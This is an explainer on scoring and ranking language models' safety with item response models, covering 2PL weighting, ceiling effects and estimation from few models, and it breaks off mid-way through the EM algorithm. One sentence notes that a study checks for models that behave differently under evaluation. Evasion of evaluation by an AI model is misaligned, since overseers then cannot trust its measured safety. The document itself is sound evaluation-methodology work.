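# Item response models for scoring and comparing the safety of language models

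## What is an item response model, and how does it score safety?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. While a conventional test score counts correct answers, an item response model uses the full record of who answered which question correctly to estimate two sets of numbers at once. One set measures how much of the tested trait each test-taker has. The other has one or more numbers for each question, describing how hard it is and how well it separates test-takers who have more of the trait from those who have less. The method comes from education, where the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS use it to report their results. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists further uses in health questionnaires, personality research, political voting and marketing.

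In 2026 researchers applied the same item response models to the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language models take the test, the questions are prompts designed to draw out harmful, untruthful or needlessly cautious behaviour, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

### From prompts to a response matrix

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. One prompt, together with its scoring rule, is an item. In HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, the items are requests for something harmful, and a language model passes an item by refusing. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so a language model passes by answering, and a refusal counts as a fail (over-refusal). In TruthfulQA, a language model passes by answering truthfully. The biology part of WMDP is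 a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a language model fails an item by choosing the correct answer.

Multiple-choice responses are easy to mark. For free text, a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, has to decide whether the response is safe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight benchmarks that use very different judges. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, uses string matching, which looks for fixed phrases in the response. HarmBench uses a general language model, SORRY-Bench a language model trained for the job, and TruthfulQA a program that measures how similar two texts are.

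Many judges grade on a scale, but the most common item response models need a pass or fail, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade each response from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), counted 4 and 5 as passes, and treated invalid responses as missing. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) counted only the highest safety category as a pass on the judged benchmarks they used. A refusal that leaks a little useful detail could therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The scoring rule is part of an item's definition, because a harsher judge makes the item harder even when the prompt stays the same.

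The passes and fails go into a response matrix, with a row for each language model, a column for each item, a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. A small invented example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average score is the sum of a row divided by the number of items. Much of the safety literature instead reports the share of unsafe responses, which is one minus this average, under names such as "attack success rate" or "jailbreak success rate".

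All three models pass item 1, so it doesn't help compare them. Real benchmarks also contain such items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 items and had 5,067 left after dropping those without usable responses and those on which every language model did the same. Models A and B tie at 0.75, although A failed item 4 and B failed item 3. They deserve to tie only if items 3 and 4 are equally good evidence of safety, which the average score assumes. Average scores are also hard or impossible to use when test-takers answer different items, a limit that Chen and colleagues point out for total scores in general. Someone who passes 60 percent of a hard set may well be more able than someone who passes 80 percent of an easy set.

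### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter or 1PL model. It gives each language model a latent safety score, θ (theta), and each item a difficulty, b, and sets the probability of a pass at

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a language model passes the item with probability 0.5. A language model whose θ is one unit above b passes with probability 0.73, one two units above with probability 0.88, and one two units below with probability 0.12.

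The formula depends on θ and b only through their difference, so adding 10 to every θ and every b would leave all the predictions unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore a convention. Analysts usually fix it by giving θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group they study, so that a θ of 1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. For a school test, the group might be a national sample of pupils, but for a safety benchmark it is the language models the researchers could run. A θ of 1 in one study therefore need not match a θ of 1 in another, even on the same benchmark.

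In the Rasch model the pass rate climbs at the same pace for every item. Real prompts differ more than that. A clear request for bomb-making instructions may split strict language models from lax ones almost perfectly, while an ambiguous prompt, or one with an erratic judge, gets refusals and answers from both. The two-parameter model, or 2PL, allows for this by giving each item a discrimination, a, alongside its difficulty:

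P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of a pass by e^a, which is about 2.7 when a is 1 and about 7.4 when a is 2. On a graph of pass probability against θ, the curve is almost flat when a is near zero and gets steeper around b as a increases. Some papers write the same model with aθ + d inside σ, where d = −ab is an "intercept" that replaces the item's difficulty. Spagliardi, Fonseca Rivera, Zhang and their colleagues all use some version of the 2PL in their safety studies, reasoning that prompts differ in how sharply they separate safer language models from less safe ones.

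Researchers occasionally use two larger models. The 3PL adds a floor, c, which is the chance that even a test-taker with a very low θ passes. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can create this floor, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judges may do the same on safety prompts. The 4PL adds a ceiling below 1, so that even a test-taker with a very high θ sometimes fails.

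### What "ability" means when the test is about safety

Textbooks call θ "ability", and the safety papers mostly keep the word. It can mislead, because in a safety setting θ measures a language model's tendency to behave in the way the benchmark rewards. Refusing to write a phishing email takes no particular skill, and a model that writes one may be very capable. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise say that both of their scores, the average and the latent one, summarise safety-aligned behaviour and not correctness against a ground truth. Psychologists have long used item response models in a similar way, fitting them to personality questionnaires, in which no answer is right or wrong.

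The meaning of θ therefore depends on the benchmark. A high θ on HarmBench indicates a strong inclination to refuse harmful requests, while on OR-Bench-Hard it indicates a willingness to answer requests that look harmful but are not. Training that makes a chatbot more cautious overall could therefore raise its θ on HarmBench and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard. On WMDP, a language model can get a high θ by knowing little biology. The mathematics is the same in all three cases, and it doesn't establish whether the trait behind the responses should be called "safety".

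### Scoring one language model, step by step

Researchers first calibrate the items by estimating each one's a and b from the responses of many language models. They then hold those values fixed and find the θ that best accounts for one particular language model's responses. Calibration may not succeed with the few dozen or few hundred language models available, but we assume for now that the item parameters are known.

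For example, a language model with θ = 1 might answer two items. Item A is fairly easy (b = 0) and discriminates moderately (a = 1). Item B is harder (b = 2) and discriminates more strongly (a = 2).

- For item A, a(θ − b) = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and P = σ(1) = 0.73.
- For item B, a(θ − b) = 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, and P = σ(−2) = 0.12.

The chance that this language model passes A, the easy item, and fails B, the hard one, is 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.64. The chance that it fails A and passes B is only about 0.03.

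In practice the responses are known and θ is not, so the calculation runs the other way: try different values of θ and keep the one that makes the observed responses most probable. Since a language model that passes everything would get an infinite θ in this way, Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add a prior, a mild assumption that values of θ follow a bell curve around 0, which pulls extreme estimates inwards. The estimate is then the θ that satisfies

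θ = Σ a(x − P),

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the sum runs over the items. Each item pushes θ up or down by the gap between what the language model did and what the item response model expected, multiplied by the item's discrimination.

A language model that passes item A and fails item B gets a θ of about 0.34, while one that fails A and passes B gets about 1.02. Both have an average score of one half, and the Rasch model would also tie them, because it gives every item the same a and so only the number of passes matters. Under the 2PL, the second language model scores higher because B's a is twice A's, not because B is harder. As long as every language model takes the same items, the responses affect the estimate only through the sum of a over the items passed, so an item's difficulty does not affect its weight. The second language model's pattern, refusing the tricky request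 and complying with the obvious one, is improbable at every θ (at most about 6 percent), but the procedure still returns an estimate for it.

How much should anyone trust such a number? Item information measures how far one response narrows the estimate of θ. In the 2PL it is

I = a²P(1 − P).

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative for language models whose θ is near its difficulty. When a pass or a fail is nearly certain beforehand, we learn little about θ from observing it. Because of the factor a², an item with twice the discrimination can give up to four times the information.

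For the language model at θ = 1, item A gives 1 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, and item B gives 4 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.42. The hard item carries about twice as much information, even though the language model will almost certainly fail it, because the higher discrimination more than makes up for the poor match in difficulty. Information adds up over items, which here makes 0.62, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total:

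1 / √0.62 ≈ 1.27.

That is a wide margin on a scale whose standard deviation is 1. A rough 95 percent interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5, which covers most language models in the group. Using the prior just described adds one unit of information and lowers the standard error to 0.79, but most of that improvement comes from the assumption, not the test.

The number of prompts a test needs depends on which items it uses. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 without a prior takes about 11 units of information. That would require 57 items like A, but only 12 items with a = 2 and b = 1, which are matched exactly to this language model and give one unit each. A very easy item, with a = 1 and b = −4, gives less than 0.007 units because the language model passes it 99.3 percent of the time. It takes about 150 such items to provide as much information as one well-matched item. A long benchmark can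 therefore provide little information about which language models are safer if nearly all of them pass it.

Average scores also have standard errors, but an item response model's standard error depends on θ, so the same benchmark may measure a moderately safe language model precisely and a very safe one poorly. The formula accounts only for chance in the responses. It assumes that a and b are known exactly and that the item response model is correct, and if either assumption is wrong, the real uncertainty is larger.

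### What the models assume

Three assumptions underlie most item response models, according to Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, and comparisons between groups need one more.

An item response model first assumes a stated number of traits. If there is only one, a single θ is assumed to capture everything about a language model that affects its pass rates. Analysts who doubt this can use a multidimensional model, which gives each language model two or three values of θ and lets an item depend on several of them at once. Whether reluctance to help with violence and reluctance to help with fraud are one tendency is an empirical question that the formula cannot settle.

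The next assumption is local independence, which means that once θ is known, the response to one item does not help predict the response to another. The calculations above used this assumption when they multiplied 0.73 by 0.88 and when they added up information. When people take a test, the usual concern is that they learn or tire along the way. This cannot happen to a language model that gets every prompt in a fresh conversation. But a benchmark may contain the same request in slightly different words, and a language model that complies with one version will probably comply with the other. The second response then adds little information, but the formula counts it as if it were independent, so the standard error comes out too small.

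*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) also lists the assumption that test-takers are independent of one another. This is harder to assume of language models than of strangers taking an exam, because many models are versions of one another.

The pass rate must also rise with θ, or at least never fall. In the 2PL, this means a must be positive for every item. This makes sense for arithmetic problems, where better pupils should do better on each one. Pooling the wrong safety items can violate the requirement. For example, if θ is the tendency to refuse and the pool includes harmless requests that the benchmark rewards answering, language models with a higher θ will fail more of those items.

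Finally, the item parameters have to hold across language models. If item B has a difficulty of 2, it must have that difficulty for small and large models, for models from different companies and, in a multilingual test, in each language. When an item is harder for one group than for another at equal θ, psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and comparisons between the groups become suspect. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their difficulties and discriminations are specific to the language models they tested, not intrinsic properties of the prompts. The warning is sensible, but it limits the method, since much of its appeal lies in scoring a new language model with item parameters from older ones.

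### From school tests to safety benchmarks

The theory grew out of dissatisfaction with raw test scores. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, observed that the characteristics of a test's items can sharply affect how a group's scores are distributed, so a score reflects the test as well as the person. A year later he set out a two-parameter model. Sijtsma and Junker recount that it used the cumulative normal curve where the 2PL now uses the logistic curve. The model owed much to Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgement in the 1920s. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published his model in 1960. Allan Birnbaum presented the logistic 2PL and 3PL in 1968, in the book by Lord and Melvin Novick that laid the foundations of the field.

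Researchers in language processing took up the idea much later, and Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to do so. Their test asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They calibrated the items on people, with about a thousand respondents for each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, so a computer program that took the test afterwards received a score on a human scale. In 2021, *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, replaced the people with 161 question-answering systems from the public leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 11,873 questions in the set they used. The safety studies also use models as test-takers, so their θ ranks language models against one another, and its zero point is not based on a human population.

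In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues released a study of 61 model configurations, each a language model with particular sampling settings. They gave each configuration the 315 harmful prompts of the MultiJail benchmark in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. They extended the 2PL with terms for language to separate a model's safety from a prompt's difficulty and from the effects of translating the prompt.

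The June study by Spagliardi and colleagues is mainly about reducing cost by finding how few items can reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, which had between 100 and 11,435 items and responses from 29 to 82 language models. For four benchmarks, they reused results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. For the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, they ran 29 language models themselves for about $100.

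Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, followed in August with a study of 192 language models, the most in any of the three studies, ranging from a billion parameters to about a trillion. They collected one response from each language model to each item in eight benchmarks, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, and fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark. They used the fits to examine which benchmarks measure the same thing, how short a test can be, and whether unusual response patterns reveal a language model that behaves differently under evaluation. Their study is not wholly independent of the June study, because the same research programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, supported both, and both include HarmBench.

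## Do item response rankings differ from rankings by average score, and are they more reliable?

### What an average score estimates

A language model that refuses 380 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests has an average score of 0.95. That score can describe how often the model refuses these 400 requests, or how often it would refuse requests of the same kind in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Their study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 22 language models on three capability benchmarks, but the distinction applies equally to safety.

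The plain average estimates both benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed list of prompts, and generalized accuracy, the expected score on similar requests, but with different margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, the only source of error is variation in the model's responses from one run to the next. The margin for generalized accuracy must also allow for the choice of prompts, since a different set would have given a somewhat different score. Most evaluators divide the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. For a model that refuses 380 of 400 prompts, a score of 0.95, this standard error is about 0.011, so a rival at 0.96 may well be no safer on similar requests. Two models can differ significantly on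 the prompts in the benchmark but not on the wider population of requests.

Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. The simplest logistic version is the Rasch model with difficulties treated as random draws from a population. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimates of generalized accuracy stayed close to the plain averages, and the intervals became narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and the fitted model helps to check some of them.

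A valid comparison of two averages requires more than narrow uncertainty intervals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a difference in attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, supports a conclusion about safety only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

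Published comparisons of attack success rates can mislead when the attacks get different numbers of tries. In one study, a new attack on a Llama 2 chatbot had a success rate of 0.89 and an established one had a rate of 0.31, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the established one had a single try. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

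In their example of inaccurate measurement, two language models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each model's responses correctly. But the judge flags 76 percent of the first model's harmful responses and 16 percent of its safe ones, which gives a measured attack success rate of 0.46. For the second model, it flags 90 percent of harmful responses and 30 percent of safe ones, which gives a rate of 0.60.

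Both problems remain with an item response model, because it uses the same response matrix as the average. The two scores differ only in how they combine the passes and fails.

### How the 2PL reorders models

Recall that the 2PL estimate depends on a language model's responses only through Σax, the sum of the discriminations of the items passed. The logarithm of the likelihood shows why:

log L(θ) = θ Σax − Σabx − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b))).

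The term Σabx contains no θ, so it moves the whole curve up or down without shifting its peak. The last sum contains no responses, so it is identical for all models that took the same items. That leaves the first term, and at the peak,

Σax = ΣaP(θ).

The right-hand side rises with θ, so a larger weighted sum Σax always means a larger θ. This still holds with a bell-curve prior, which adds a θ to the right-hand side. Ranking models by θ is therefore the same as ranking them by Σax.

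In the Rasch model, Σax is the number of passes times a constant. Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, that the number of passes contains all the information about θ in the responses. When all language models answer the same items, a Rasch analysis therefore always ranks them in the same order as their average scores, though it can change the spacing between them. The 2PL can change the order, but only by giving items unequal weights.

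Hard items do not earn extra credit just for being hard, though published examples can give that impression. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) presents two models that both answer 83.3 percent of the questions correctly. The model that does better on the hard questions gets the higher θ, but those questions also discriminate more. Difficulty does affect the weights in the 3PL, where a pass on an item far above a model's level counts for less because it may be luck.

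A small invented test shows a reversal:

| | Item 1 (a = 2) | Item 2 (a = 2) | Item 3 (a = 0.5) | Item 4 (a = 0.5) | Average score | Σax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |

Model E passes more items than model D but ranks lower. If all four items have a difficulty of 0 and θ has a standard normal prior, D gets a θ of about 0.51 and E about 0.16. Other difficulties would change both estimates but keep D ahead. The standard errors are around 0.6, so four items are too few to establish which model ranks higher. In a long test with the same mixture of items, the errors would shrink and the reversal could become statistically significant.

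### Weights and grave harms

Suppose items 1 and 2 ask for insulting jokes, and items 3 and 4 ask for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Model D refuses the jokes but helps with the pathogen, yet the 2PL ranks it above model E. Anyone choosing a chatbot for the public would presumably want E ranked above D.

Even when calculated correctly, an item's discrimination doesn't measure how harmful a failure on that item would be. The most harmful requests may be especially likely to have low discrimination. If nearly every model refuses them, and the few failures come from quirks of particular models, those failures will correlate weakly with results on the rest of the benchmark.

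On the other hand, a low discrimination is often a sign of a bad item. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of attacks and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. An average gives such prompts the same weight as any other. The 2PL weights a prompt by how well responses to it agree with the rest of the benchmark, whatever the benchmark measures. It therefore gives these prompts little weight if refusing them is unrelated to refusing the others. But if cautious models refuse the dating question and lax ones answer it, its discrimination will be high, and refusing it needlessly will raise a model's θ.

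Equal weighting is also a choice. It gives each type of harm influence in proportion to the number of prompts about it, and that number may reflect which prompts were easy to write. An evaluator who thinks some failures are worse than others can use explicit severity weights, which neither the average nor the 2PL includes.

Psychometricians have long disagreed about items with unequal discriminations. According to Truong and Koyejo, Rasch's followers hold that such items do not measure a single thing and that test makers should discard those that misfit. Their opponents would keep the items and model the differences, because they think a statistical model should describe the data. In our example, the Rasch policy could remove the pathogen prompts altogether, which would be worse for a safety test than giving them a low weight. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler model where it fits adequately.

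### How far the rankings differ in practice

Spagliardi and colleagues found that θ and the average score ranked models very similarly on each of their six safety benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. Among 77 models, a rank correlation of 0.97 corresponds to a typical shift of about five places (the root mean square, ignoring ties). Such a shift hardly matters in the middle of a leaderboard, but it could change which model comes first.

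We should expect the two rankings to agree closely on long tests, because unequal weights average out. As a rough illustration, suppose 400 items have equal pass rates, correlate with one another at 0.1, and have weights whose standard deviation is 0.61 times their mean, the spread Spagliardi and colleagues found on HarmBench. The weighted and unweighted sums then correlate at 0.996. With only 20 such items, the correlation drops to about 0.95, so weighting matters more for short tests.

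How much the discriminations vary should matter as well. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven capability benchmarks in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Six came from a public leaderboard with 2,211 language models, and the seventh was a mathematics test with results for 140 models. The more the discriminations varied, the less the ranking by θ agreed with the ranking by accuracy, both among all models and among the top fifth. On one mathematics benchmark, two large Qwen models ranked much higher by θ than by accuracy. Qu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may underestimate those two models, but the difference in rank alone cannot establish that, since it would also appear if θ overestimated them.

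Spagliardi and colleagues report that, across the safety benchmarks, the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean ranges from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts, to 0.97 on the biology part of WMDP. So the high rank correlations do not come only from benchmarks whose items have nearly equal discriminations.

Agreement between item response rankings and average-score rankings is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because both scores come from the same responses. A lucky run or a lenient judge would push both scores in the same direction, so the rankings could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong.

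### Scores near the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues claim one advantage for θ, which is that it separates the safest models more finely than average scores do. Many chatbots now refuse nearly everything on the easier benchmarks, so their averages are all just below 1. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people, 67 of the 77 language models score above 0.95, but their θ values range from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with averages of 0.957 and 0.999 can therefore differ by nearly five units of θ.

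The average scores, 0.957 and 0.999, already separate the two models. On 1,000 items, they correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. The difference of 42 is more than six times its standard error, even if we treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. The gap between the averages looks small only because both are close to 1. Reporting the failure rates, 4.3 percent and 0.1 percent, would make it obvious without an item response model.

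Much of the distance in θ can come from the shape of the logistic curve. Converting the two averages to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives 3.10 and 6.91. These are 3.8 units apart, even though the conversion uses no information about individual items. A Rasch model would spread the language models out in a similar way and keep their order the same.

The stretching is also uneven. On a test of 1,000 items, one additional pass raises the log-odds by about 0.025 for a model at 0.957, and by 0.69 for a model that moves from 0.998 to 0.999. The standard errors grow along with the gaps. If the items have equal difficulty and a discrimination of 1, and no prior is used, the standard error of θ is 0.16 at an average of 0.957 and 1.0 at 0.999. The gap of 0.7 units between a model with one unsafe response and a model with two is then well within the margin of error, but it would look like a real difference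 in a plot of θ without error bars.

The prior also strongly affects estimates at the top of the scale. In the study's estimating equation, θ = Σa(x − P), a θ of 6.06 means that the weighted sum of passes is 6.06 higher than the fitted item response model predicts. If the discriminations are near 1 and the language model gave one unsafe response, the fitted model would predict about seven. The responses would raise θ further, but the prior lowers it, so a wider prior would have produced a larger estimate. A unit on this scale is also not a standard deviation of the tested group. A standard normal distribution would put 12 percent of models above 1.19, but at least 67 of the 77 are at or above it.

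θ can rank models that have equal average scores. On 1,000 items, only 50 different scores are possible above 0.95, so some of the 67 models in that range must tie. If two models each gave ten unsafe responses, the 2PL will rank them by the discriminations of the ten items that each one failed. This ranking uses information that the average omits, but it is fragile, because the discrimination of an item that 75 of 77 models pass depends on which two models failed.

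### Is the weighted ranking more precise?

There is a good theoretical argument for θ. If the 2PL is correct and the discriminations are known exactly, the weighted sum uses the responses as efficiently as possible and the plain average wastes some of them. When all items are about equally well matched to a language model, the average captures a fraction

1 / (1 + CV²)

of the available information, where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean. With HarmBench's value of 0.61, the fraction is 0.73. With WMDP's 0.97 it is 0.52, so the average would need nearly twice as many items to be equally precise. On a benchmark with thousands of items both scores may be precise enough for this not to matter, but on a short test it should.

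Spagliardi and colleagues' results give some idea of whether this gain occurs in practice. They drew items at random, ranked ten held-out models by each score, and correlated each ranking with the ranking by average score on the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk and has a CV of 0.92, six items gave a correlation of 0.74 for θ and 0.73 for the average. With 38 items, both reached 0.93. In nine of the twelve comparisons they tabulate across the six benchmarks, the two correlations are within 0.02 of each other. In the other three, two on WMDP and one on Anthropic Red Team, the average's correlation is higher by 0.03 to 0.06.

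The tie on six AIR-Bench items is disappointing for θ. With so few items and such varied discriminations, weighting items by discrimination should have helped noticeably if the theory's conditions held. Perhaps the estimated discriminations are too noisy, or the 2PL fits the data too poorly, for the gain to appear.

These comparisons are biased towards the average score, however, because they use the full average as the target. Spagliardi and colleagues use this target for all their methods, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise judge short tests by how well they recover full benchmark scores. The target suits their purpose, which is to find a substitute that takes less testing than the score people already use. But it cannot show that θ is better than the average, because the full average agrees with itself perfectly. If θ gave a truer ranking, every departure from the average would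 still count as an error.

In the Anthropic Red Team results, θ and the average score are nearly equal with 51 random items, at 0.79 and 0.78, but with 260 items θ reaches only 0.91 while the average reaches 0.96. θ may be converging on a different ranking that is better than the average's, or poor estimates of discrimination near the ceiling may be distorting it. Either would produce these numbers, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

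### Tests that could favour one score

A fairer test splits the items at random into two halves, uses each score to rank the models on both halves, and repeats this over many splits. The more reliable score is the one whose two rankings agree more closely on average. Neither score is the standard for judging the other, so either could prove more reliable. The item discriminations should be estimated from the responses of other language models, since otherwise the responses of the models being tested would help set the item weights.

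Researchers have run tests of this kind outside safety. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applied an item response model to 17 language models that marked students' answers, and found their θ values highly stable between halves. This does not show that θ is more reliable than the average score, which might be just as stable. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) divided 500 mathematics problems into five sets of 100 and estimated θ for 138 language models on each set. Adding the length of each language model's written reasoning to the item response model reduced the total variance of θ across the sets from 2.34 to 2.01. However, a method can also lower this variance by shrinking all its estimates towards zero, a problem that comparing ranks avoids.

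Even if rankings by θ were clearly more consistent across split halves, the problem in the pathogen example would remain. The 2PL gives most weight to items that agree with the others, which tends to make two halves of a test agree. A ranking can therefore become more repeatable while giving less weight to the failures that matter most.

An outside criterion is therefore more convincing, if one exists. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 medical exam questions in 11 topics, fitted a 2PL to each topic, and ranked the language models by their average θ. They then checked whether this ranking or the ranking by accuracy agreed better with independent medical evaluations. Six of these evaluations correlated with the exam rankings at their chosen threshold (p < 0.10). The θ ranking agreed better with four of the six and tied with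 the accuracy ranking on the other two.

One of the four was a safety evaluation covering 14 of the models. Its rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order) was 0.552 with θ and 0.508 with accuracy, a difference of about two pairs out of 91. None of the four differences was statistically significant. Luo and colleagues argue that the consistent direction of the differences is the appropriate evidence, given how few models the evaluations share. But if the two scores were equally good, four independent, untied comparisons would all favour the same score one time in eight, and these four are not fully independent because two come from the same public voting site. The result is therefore only weak evidence for θ. This θ also measures medical knowledge, so the result does not show whether a latent safety score improves on an average of refusals.

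The same study found that accuracy agreed slightly better, on average, with the three benchmarks that had supplied its questions (0.866 against 0.858). Luo and colleagues attributed this to accuracy being a direct summary of those questions. A study that judged the methods only by these benchmarks would have concluded that the average was better.

An outside criterion is harder to find for safety than for medicine. Spagliardi and colleagues decided against using other benchmarks as the criterion because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm. There is no particular reason to expect a model's θ on bioweapon knowledge to predict whether it refuses to help with fraud. Records of harmful behaviour in actual use would be a better criterion if they covered enough models under similar conditions.

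### Two theories of capability, and the case for the average

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that average scores and item response scores measure different quantities. Asking which is more reliable assumes that they measure the same one. In their account, an average rests on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and defines capability as expected performance on a population of questions. Item response theory defines capability as a hidden trait, θ, that produces the responses and whose value depends on the statistical model that defines it. Two language models can therefore have equal accuracy but different values of θ without either measure being wrong.

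Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight language and reasoning tasks, using several phrasings of each question. Accuracy and θ mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and a higher θ on the word-category task because that task's questions were harder. This is consistent with the derivation above because the two tasks use different sets of items.

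They don't consider any theory best in general, and propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers state what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure they assume in the tasks, and which sources of variation they average over or hold constant. They also recommend repeating the analysis under another theory to see whether the conclusions still hold. For safety rankings, this check takes almost no extra work once someone has fitted the 2PL, and if two models change places, it is worth examining the prompts responsible.

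Jo and Wilson also discuss two objections. Some researchers see benchmarks as engineering tools and think a simple standard number is enough if it tracks progress. Others care mainly about predicting what happens after deployment, including safety incidents, and much less about whether a score has a neat interpretation. Jo and Wilson reply that even a rule of thumb involves assumptions about what counts as noise, and that an explicit theory clarifies what a score is predicting. Both replies are reasonable, but they are reasons to state one's assumptions, which an evaluator can do while reporting an average.

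The average also has advantages. Anyone can recompute it from the responses without calibration, and it is still the share of prompts that a model handled safely, even if the items measure several unrelated things. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves advise running the full benchmark for one-off evaluations, partly because this avoids modelling assumptions.

Testing a third model cannot change which of two models has the higher average score, but it can change which ranks higher under the 2PL. The third model's responses alter the estimated discriminations, which determine how much each item counts towards every model's score. Two models could therefore change places on a leaderboard although neither had given a new response. How often this would happen depends on how precisely the discriminations can be estimated from the available models.

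## Can the parameters be estimated from so few models?

Safety researchers have thousands of questions but few models to try them on, whereas an exam board can try out a few dozen questions on thousands of pupils. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,067 usable items and at most 192 language models, and Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated the 11,435 questions of SafetyBench on 29 models. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites a rule of thumb from human testing that accurate item estimates require more than 500 test-takers and more than 20 items.

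A long benchmark gives plenty of data on each language model's θ. But each item has only one response per language model, so a SafetyBench item's difficulty and discrimination both have to be estimated from 29 passes and fails.

A short calculation shows how little that is. If we already knew every θ and b, one response would carry

(θ − b)²P(1 − P)

units of information about a. A language model right at the item's difficulty contributes nothing, because its pass probability is one half whatever the value of a. The useful ones lie some way above or below. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and language models whose θ follows a standard normal curve, the average is 0.144 units per language model. The standard error of a is then 0.49 with 29 language models, 0.19 with 192 and 0.08 with 1,000. With 29, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.96, so the item could be nearly worthless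 or twice as informative per unit of θ as it really is. This is a favourable case, since we never know θ exactly and many safety items are far too easy to have language models on both sides.

### Four ways to fit the model

If we knew every θ, we could find an item's a and b by ordinary logistic regression. If we knew a and b, we could find θ as in the worked example. At the start we know none of the three, and the estimation methods differ mainly in how they deal with that.

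Marginal maximum likelihood avoids estimating individual θ values during calibration. It assumes that θ follows a bell curve across language models and averages over the curve. The standard algorithm, expectation–maximisation (EM), has been in use since 1981 and works like this:

1. Choose a grid of θ values, say from −4 to 4, weight them by the bell curve, and give every item a starting a and b.
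2. For each language model, calculate how probable each grid value is, given its responses and the current item parameters. Summing over language models gives an expected number of them at each grid value, and an expected number of passes on each item there. This is the E step.
3. For each item, fit a logistic curve to those expected numbers, which gives a new a and b. This is the M step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters stop changing.

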